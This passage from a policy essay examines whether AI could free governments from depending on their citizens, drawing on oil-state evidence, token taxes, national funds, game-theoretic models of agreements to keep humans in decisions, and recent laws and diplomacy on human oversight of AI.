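With *ε* at 0.5, the limit is about 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, but under 10% when capital receives 90%. No real government taxes labor all the way to this limit. Still, a state that needs a third of output to fund itself could in principle raise that much from taxes on labor in the first case but not in the second.

Whether governments would then abandon their citizens also depends on who can remove those governments from office. Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies because parties compete for votes and so must respond when many voters lose out. Growth also makes the rich less reluctant to pay taxes, since an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. He expects more danger in poorer countries, which attract foreign factories mainly through cheap labour, because robots could bring those factories back to rich countries.

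In 2021, Boix thought machines would most likely replace everyone except highly skilled workers. If they replace those workers too, the income from production goes to the owners of capital. The poor would then have more reason to demand redistribution, and the owners would have more to lose from letting them vote.

### What oil has done to governments

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil tended to be more authoritarian. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for farm products. He found some evidence for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and their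 economies can grow without the social changes that usually accompany democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. Equatorial Guinea's ruler, for example, took power in 1979, well before the country became a large oil producer in the 1990s, so oil can't have caused his dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to see whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on its resources. They found that countries generally didn't, and some tests even suggested that resources helped democracy.

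Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this may be true of the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit. Developing countries then gained control of their oil, and from about 1980 oil made a move to democracy clearly less likely. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. It also makes oil more relevant to AI, because oil's political effect depended on whether the money reached the government. A country that merely hosts another country's AI companies might not become a rentier state.

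Even when the money reaches the government, the results for citizens vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocratic rulers who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained extremely poor. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

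Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers bought support with public services because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI. Better surveillance could detect a revolt before it began, and armed drones could put it down. A ruler who no longer feared a revolt might stop providing services such as hospitals.

Norway used its oil money for its people without such a threat. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and independent courts, before it discovered oil. It saved much of the money in a national fund that is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already very democratic did not, which suggests that Norway's success wasn't just luck.

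These cases cast doubt on Drago and Laine's proposed warning sign, which is that a state's revenue starts to look like a resource exporter's. By their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norwegians are among the richest people in the world, while 73.5% of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government's source of income affects what it is tempted to do, but in Norway voters could stop it from doing so.

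### Whether oil states beat their rivals

There is little sign that oil states that neglect their citizens are overtaking their neighbours, though they should be if neglect gave a state an advantage. Equatorial Guinea's government has stayed in power for decades, but it hasn't become strong enough for other states to copy or fear it. Survival under the norm against conquest is weak evidence of an advantage, since poorly governed states without oil usually survive too.

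Kuwait shows how weak a rich rentier state can be. In 1990, Iraq, which had a much larger population and army, occupied it in about two days. An American-led coalition restored its independence the following year. Kuwait looked after its citizens well, so neglect of them didn't cause its defeat. Its wealth couldn't make up for its small size, and it needed states with strong industries and armies to protect it.

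Over longer periods, a state that can live off resources may fall behind because it never develops anything else. Frankel, in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, compares colonies in the Americas. Spain's colonies had gold and sugar and at first seemed more valuable than England's, but that wealth produced a small ruling class that lived off it. The future United States had almost no gold, so its governments had to encourage private business, which prepared it much better for the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is rough, because the American South also had plantations and a rich ruling class. Still, it suggests that economies that used few of their people's talents did worse in competition.

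Some oil states seem to have drawn the same lesson. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme aims to build up other industries, and the government has relaxed some restrictions on women during the same period. Demand for oil may fall, which gives the government a reason to make these changes. Drago and Laine argue that a state with advanced AI wouldn't face this pressure, since AI doesn't run out and keeps improving.

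The comparison with oil is also weakest here. Oil brings in money but can't design a factory or run a ministry, so an oil state that neglects its people becomes weaker in everything except oil. A state with machines that could do all of these jobs would not be weakened in this way. Oil states are therefore good evidence about how rulers treat people they don't need, but poor evidence about whether a fully automated state would beat its rivals.

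### Losing a reason and facing a penalty

Warnings about AI and citizens often combine two claims. One is that governments will no longer gain from serving their citizens. The other is that rivals will overtake governments that still do. Drago and Laine mostly argue for the first, but add that a state that taxed AI to give everyone an income could fall behind others.

Suppose Calder spends $10 billion a year on schools. Today, educated workers pay an extra $15 billion in tax, so even a selfish government comes out $5 billion ahead. Once machines do most of the work, the extra tax falls to $2 billion and the schools cost the government a net $8 billion. A dictator might then close them and keep the money. He would have the same temptation if Calder were the only country in the world.

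If Calder's government has a revenue of $400 billion, that $8 billion is only 2% of it. A rival without this expense would gain very little on Calder each year, and nothing if its rulers spent as much on palaces. A government would therefore lose its incentive to run schools well before it became unable to afford them. Citizens could lose a great deal even where their state faces no serious competition, or keep a great deal despite serious competition.

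The two problems also need different solutions. Elections can deal with a lost incentive, because voters want schools for their own children whether or not the treasury profits. But if serving its citizens left Calder too weak to defend itself, elections couldn't remove that outside penalty. Voters would have to choose between schools and security unless Calder reached an agreement with Maren or improved its defence.

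Some historical evidence suggests that technology can create this kind of penalty. Drago and Laine describe a model from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes et al., 2024) in which states can choose only among forms of society strong enough to survive. New technology changes which forms can survive. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated both battles and society. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If AI is like bronze, the strongest states may be ones in which a few people control it.

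In the model, a new technology that makes better societies possible can still leave people worse off, but only if those societies are weaker than their rivals and so may not last. A state that controls its AI through an elected parliament could have the same data centres and drones as a dictatorship. Unless letting people vote makes its machines less effective, its only disadvantage is what it spends on its citizens. Bronze favoured small elites because there wasn't enough metal to arm everyone, but nothing similar limits how many people can vote on how a state uses its AI.

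### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" to replace some of the revenue that governments would lose if people stopped working. AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. The tax would be a percentage of that charge.

The tax would apply where the customer is, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centre abroad. Countries without AI companies of their own would also receive money. The tax would cover only final consumption, so a person who pays for an AI tutor would pay it, but a factory that uses AI to plan its production wouldn't.

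This last feature matters a lot for competition. If Calder introduced the tax and Maren didn't, Calder's factories could still sell abroad at the same prices, and its laboratories and armed forces would pay no more for AI. Calder's consumers would pay more for AI or use less of it, so some useful activity would be lost, but the tax would slow growth much less than a tax on investment would. It is also fairly easy to raise or lower.

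Collecting the tax would be harder, because a provider could report fewer tokens than it sold, and Irwin and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot yet check this reliably. They suggest that cloud companies keep independent records, that tax offices charge a standard amount if those records fail, and that auditors inspect the system itself as a last resort. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own machines might escape all three. High taxes can also lead innovative companies to leave, though a tax on customers gives them less reason to go than a tax on profits.

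Foreign governments might object as well. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, many of which came from American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. If most of Calder's AI came from Maren, Maren could do the same. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that groups of countries act together, since a large market is harder to threaten than a small one.

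Even a tax that worked perfectly wouldn't make the government depend on its citizens again. Suppose Calder gives an unemployed woman $100 and she spends it all on AI services. At a rate of 10%, about $9 comes back in tax. A government that cared only about revenue would keep the $100. The tax can pay for schools and pensions, but something else has to make the government spend it on them. Irwin and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and want governments to pass such laws while they still have a reason to.

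### Making citizens owners

Citizens could also own part of the machines. A country might put shares in AI companies into a national fund, as Norway did with its oil money, or give shares to each person directly. People would then receive an income even if nobody wanted to hire them.

Norway limits government spending from the fund to its expected return, which it estimates at about 3% a year. With $300,000 in the fund per person, that is about $9,000 each per year. A fund of the same size in Calder could pay this out indefinitely without shrinking if its return were as good.

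Broad ownership by itself does little to weaken a state in competition, because a factory produces the same amount whether ten people own it or ten million do. The effect depends on how the fund gets its shares and how much of the income its owners spend. If Calder seizes the shares, investors may take their next project to Maren. If it buys them with tax revenue, it has to raise the tax somewhere. And if Calder's ten million owners spend most of their dividends while Maren's few owners reinvest nearly everything, Maren will grow faster. This disadvantage grows with the economy, though Calder could limit it by paying a fixed income and reinvesting the rest.

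A government that controls a national fund can stop the payments, so citizens are only as safe as their power to vote that government out. Individual shares are harder to take away, especially if foreign companies issued them, but poor people may sell theirs early and end up with nothing. A law against selling would prevent this, but it would also keep people from using their wealth when they most need it.

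Calder could instead keep its government dependent on people by reserving some essential jobs for them. If human soldiers guarded the data centres and human officials had to carry out arrests, a leader who lost all public support might have nobody to obey him. This could be fairly cheap if the number of such jobs stayed the same while the economy grew. Requiring people throughout the army and the economy would give citizens more leverage, but the cost to Calder would rise as Maren's machines improved.

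Elections cost far less than that. Norway's experience and Masi and Ricciuti's findings suggest that elections protect people best when they are well established before the money arrives. A government that still needs its citizens' taxes has a reason to accept a constitution that gives them control of the fund. Once it can get its revenue from machines, it has much less reason to agree, and its citizens have less to bargain with.

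## Whether states can protect human roles together

A constitution can bind Calder's government to its own citizens, but it can't bind Maren. If Calder's approval law is costly, Calder can keep it more safely if Maren adopts one too. Whether an agreement to keep both laws would last depends on what each state gains by breaking it and how soon the other finds out.

### One round and many

Suppose two governments each choose whether to keep people in economic decisions or remove them. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to each government, with Calder's payoff first. They count growth, security and any value the government places on having people in charge.

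| | Maren keeps people | Maren removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **Calder keeps people** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Calder removes people** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Maren keeps people in economic decisions, Calder gets a payoff of 4 by removing them and 3 by keeping them. If Maren removes people, Calder gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping them. Calder therefore does better by removing people whatever Maren does, and the same is true for Maren. Both end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both kept people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising beforehand to keep people doesn't help, because each side still gains by breaking its promise.

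But states deal with each other for decades, so Calder can threaten to dismiss its approvers if Maren dismisses its own. Let the discount factor *d* be the value a government places on a payoff in the next round, relative to the same payoff now. Suppose Maren breaks the agreement, Calder finds out after *n* rounds, and both then remove people for good. Maren gets 4 in each of the first *n* rounds and 1 in every round after that. If it had kept the agreement, it would have got 3 every time. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

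3/(1 − *d*) ≥ [4(1 − *d*^*n*) + *d*^*n*]/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to

*d*^*n* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

If breaking ranks pays 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78. With one round a year, the table shows how long Calder can take to discover a breach before Maren would do better by cheating:

| Discount factor | Breaking ranks pays 4 | Breaking ranks pays 10 |
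|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 3 years | restraint fails even after 1 year |

States will probably gain more from breaking an agreement as machines improve, so an agreement that holds today could fail later even if inspections stay the same. Politics also affects how heavily a state discounts future punishment. A leader who expects to lose power in two years may not care much about a punishment that starts in five.

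The formula also assumes that Calder can push Maren's payoff down to 1 once Calder discovers the breach. If Maren has gained a lasting lead by then and still gets 2 a round, the threshold rises from a third to a half. If Maren still gets 3, the threat doesn't deter Maren.

### When restraint needs no enforcement

Now suppose that a state that removes people while the other keeps them gets only 2, perhaps because the machines make expensive mistakes. If Maren keeps people, Calder gets 3 by keeping them and 2 by removing them, so it has no reason to cheat. Mutual restraint is then stable without inspectors or threats, as it is whenever removing people alone yields less than 3.

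A state may still remove people out of fear, because it gets 0 if it keeps them and the other state does not. If Calder thinks Maren will keep people with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from keeping its own people and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from removing them. Keeping them is better only if *q* is above a half. The two governments here need reassurance about each other's plans more than a way to punish each other.

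If people improve decisions so much that Calder's payoff from being the only state to keep them is more than 1, Calder should keep them whatever Maren does. Since human reviewers help with some tasks and hurt with others, the two states could face a prisoner's dilemma over bond trading but not over where to build a railway. They would then need an agreement only on bond trading.

Governments may misjudge which of these situations they are in. If Maren's leaders believe that removing people unilaterally yields 4 when it really yields 2, they will break the agreement anyway. Good public evidence about how machine-run banks perform could therefore protect an agreement as effectively as inspections do.

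### What an inspector could check

When an agreement does need enforcement, someone has to check whether people are really making the decisions. Maren, for example, could formally comply with a treaty on loan approvals by hiring thousands of officers who sign everything.

Rejection rates wouldn't expose them. With the 2% error rate used earlier, a careful officer who catches 60% of the errors will reject about 2.2% of all files, including correct decisions she overturns by mistake. A careless officer can reject 2.2% at random, and the two officers' records will look the same.

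Inspectors could tell the two apart by planting errors. If they slipped 100 faulty files into each officer's pile, the careful officer would catch about 60 and the careless one about two. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. But Maren would have to let a rival's inspectors put false applications into its banks and read confidential files, without warning the staff. Its officers could also go back to signing everything as soon as the inspectors left.

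Calder could watch Maren's growth figures instead. Suppose Maren's annual growth varies with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If removing people adds half a point, Calder needs about 64 years of data before the change reaches two standard errors. If it adds two points, Calder needs about four years. Even that may be too long, since Calder has only two years if the discount factor is 0.9 and the payoff for breaking ranks is 10.

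Courts meet the same difficulty within one country. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by machines. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This is a sensible way to look past a formal approver, but a court can order a bank to hand over its records, and Calder has no court that can order Maren to do the same.

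States could check compliance with an agreement more easily if it covered only a few very large decisions made in public. A named official could explain each decision at a hearing and answer questions about the alternatives. She might have a machine write her answers, but pretending that she made the decision herself would be harder during an hour of questions than when signing a form.

### Tax rates and the global minimum

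Corporate tax is an example of states undercutting one another. A government that lowers its rate can attract companies and profits from abroad, which gives other governments a reason to lower theirs. The average rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to below 25% in the early 2020s. Ireland attracted many American companies with a rate of 12.5%, and the United States cut its federal rate from 35% to 21% in 2018.

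Most countries never came close to abolishing corporate tax. Rich countries still collect at least as large a share of national income from it as they did in the 1980s, partly because they removed exemptions as they cut rates. Britain raised its main rate from 19% to 25% in 2023. Companies also want customers, skilled workers and reliable courts, and they will pay some tax to get them. If competition affects rules requiring human involvement in a similar way, it might gradually remove the most costly approval rules and leave the rest.

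In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay a minimum of 15% tax in each country. The rules leave countries little to gain from undercutting that rate. Suppose a group based in Calder books its profits in Maren, which taxes them at 5%. Calder can collect the missing 10%, and if it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The group pays 15% either way, so Maren's low rate attracts no companies, and other governments collect the revenue it gives up. In the game, this is like lowering the payoff from breaking ranks below 3. Ireland raised its rate for large groups to 15% in 2024.

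The United States never adopted these rules, and in 2025 the Trump administration rejected the agreement and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to keep the global minimum tax but make a large exception for companies from the United States, the country best placed to resist it. Groups with American parent companies are exempt from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. These groups still owe the minimum taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their borders, and the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits.

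Calder could try something similar by charging foreign firms whatever they saved by removing people. Measurement would be difficult because, while tax offices can start from a company's audited accounts, nobody keeps comparable records of how carefully its managers make decisions.

### How strict rules spread abroad

Trade sometimes spreads strict rules instead of lax ones. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). American law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than other states, and carmakers met them to keep selling in such a large market. Other states later adopted California's limits, and Congress tightened the national ones in 1990. German carmakers, who already built cleaner cars for American buyers, supported stricter limits in Europe.

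In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains how EU rules can spread abroad even when no other government copies them. The EU needs a large market, officials who can enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules also have to apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than different standards in different places.

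Calder's law could meet all of these conditions except the last. A foreign bank that wants to lend to Calder's residents has to follow Calder's law wherever its head office is. But the bank can have officers approve its loans in Calder and let software approve them in Maren. To do this, it only has to skip the officers' approval in Maren, while a carmaker might need separate production lines to make two kinds of engine.

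The law is also hard to enforce on imported goods. Customs officers can test a car's exhaust, but they cannot tell by inspecting a chair whether a person or a program chose the timber supplier. Since January 2026, steel, cement and several other goods imported into the EU have incurred a charge for the carbon emitted in producing them. But a factory can measure its fuel and electricity use far more easily than it can measure human judgement.

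### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

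For most systems, this allows a human to monitor the system without approving each decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, dismissal, access to public benefits and assessments of individuals' creditworthiness. The list doesn't generally cover business loans, investment, pricing or the choice of suppliers, so it wouldn't include the factory loan that takes three weeks in Calder.

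Part of the Act may spread abroad. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to companies around the world that place AI systems on the EU market. A developer that builds an override button for European customers will probably leave it in the versions it sells elsewhere, because removing it saves almost nothing. But a customer in Maren doesn't have to employ anyone to press it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. For systems used in employment and credit assessment, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by safety laws, such as machinery, they start in August 2028.

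The EU's main explanation for the delay was that companies needed standards and guidelines before the duties applied. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying this and denying that the EU was "backing down from the rules". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason, and a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet.

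Competition also played some part. The Decoder reports that the package was meant to boost Europe's competitiveness while protecting its citizens, and TRT World mentions reports of lobbying by American and European technology firms. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that, despite the talk of competitiveness, the EU has mostly gained time.

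The delay is only weak evidence that rivalry makes states give up human oversight, because the missing standards were a real obstacle and the EU kept Article 14. If the EU postponed the duties again in 2027 with the standards finished, that would be much stronger evidence.

### California's ban on dismissal by machine

California has gone further for a narrower set of decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the system's output, the employer can't use it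 for that decision.

This requires more than a signature. If someone shows in a legal dispute that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the law or didn't primarily rely on the system. But National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies".

The penalty is also only $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $70, like the loan officer's, an employer saves money by skipping reviews unless it expects to pay the penalty for at least 14% of those it skips. But damages and legal fees could make skipping reviews much more expensive.

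Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill as "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. A human manager in California may still decide to replace a whole department with software. A companion law, SB 951, requires more detailed notices of mass layoffs caused by automation but doesn't forbid the layoffs.

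SB 947 also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with federal laws or contracts on defence, national security, space or aircraft development. Competition between states is fiercest in defence, so the exemption could be a sign that lawmakers protect human decisions only where rivalry is weak. But they may instead have wanted to avoid a conflict with federal law.

The law is unlikely to spread through the market as the exhaust limits did, because a company can have people check dismissals only in California. Other states could still copy it, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* reports that a handful are working on similar laws.

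### Chinese rulings on replaced workers

Chinese courts have protected workers whom companies replaced with AI. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month at a technology company in Hangzhou. When AI took over his job, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him.

In a decision published in April 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. Chinese law allows a company to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation, and the court held that adopting AI didn't qualify. In an earlier dispute in Beijing, an arbitration panel found that a company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive and couldn't make its employee bear the risk.

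Zhou's job had been to check a language model's output for illegal or private material, so he was part of the human supervision of an AI system. The case was about his contract and compensation, not whether a person had to do the checking. Thubron writes in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* that companies can still reorganise around AI if they negotiate, offer training and propose reasonable new jobs. The rulings make it more expensive to replace people but don't reserve any decisions for humans.

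They do show that a state can put such costs on its companies while competing hard in AI. China's leaders are pushing companies to adopt the technology even as courts side with displaced workers, according to *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026). National rules may follow, since the State Council said in May that it was working on comprehensive legislation, according to *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026).

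### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the United States and China would do more to relieve the pressure than any of these laws, because each is the other's main rival in AI. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to begin talks between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

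Human control has since become part of the talks. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action by itself. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)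 reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

Neither government has announced any limit on letting machines make economic decisions. The closest suggestion came in May, when Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that the two sides could share experience of AI's effects on youth employment. Such an exchange would not cover whether humans or machines make economic decisions.

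Military decisions may be easier to agree on because a machine that starts a war by accident also harms the state that built it. The payoff to a state that removes people while its rival keeps them may therefore be less than 3. The prospect of acting faster still tempts states to remove people. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their adversaries.

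Most economic decisions do not carry this shared danger. If a program in Maren approves a bad loan, Maren bears most of the loss, and Calder has little reason to offer Maren anything in return for keeping a human approver. Automated trading is a possible exception, since a crash can spread between countries within minutes and exchanges already record every order.

The dialogue could make later agreements easier to check. Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two governments can warn each other of serious incidents, they need rules requiring their own companies to report them. Such reports could reveal some failures of human control sooner, though they probably wouldn't reveal that a bank's officers were signing documents without reading them.

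But the two governments may not be willing to go much further. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.
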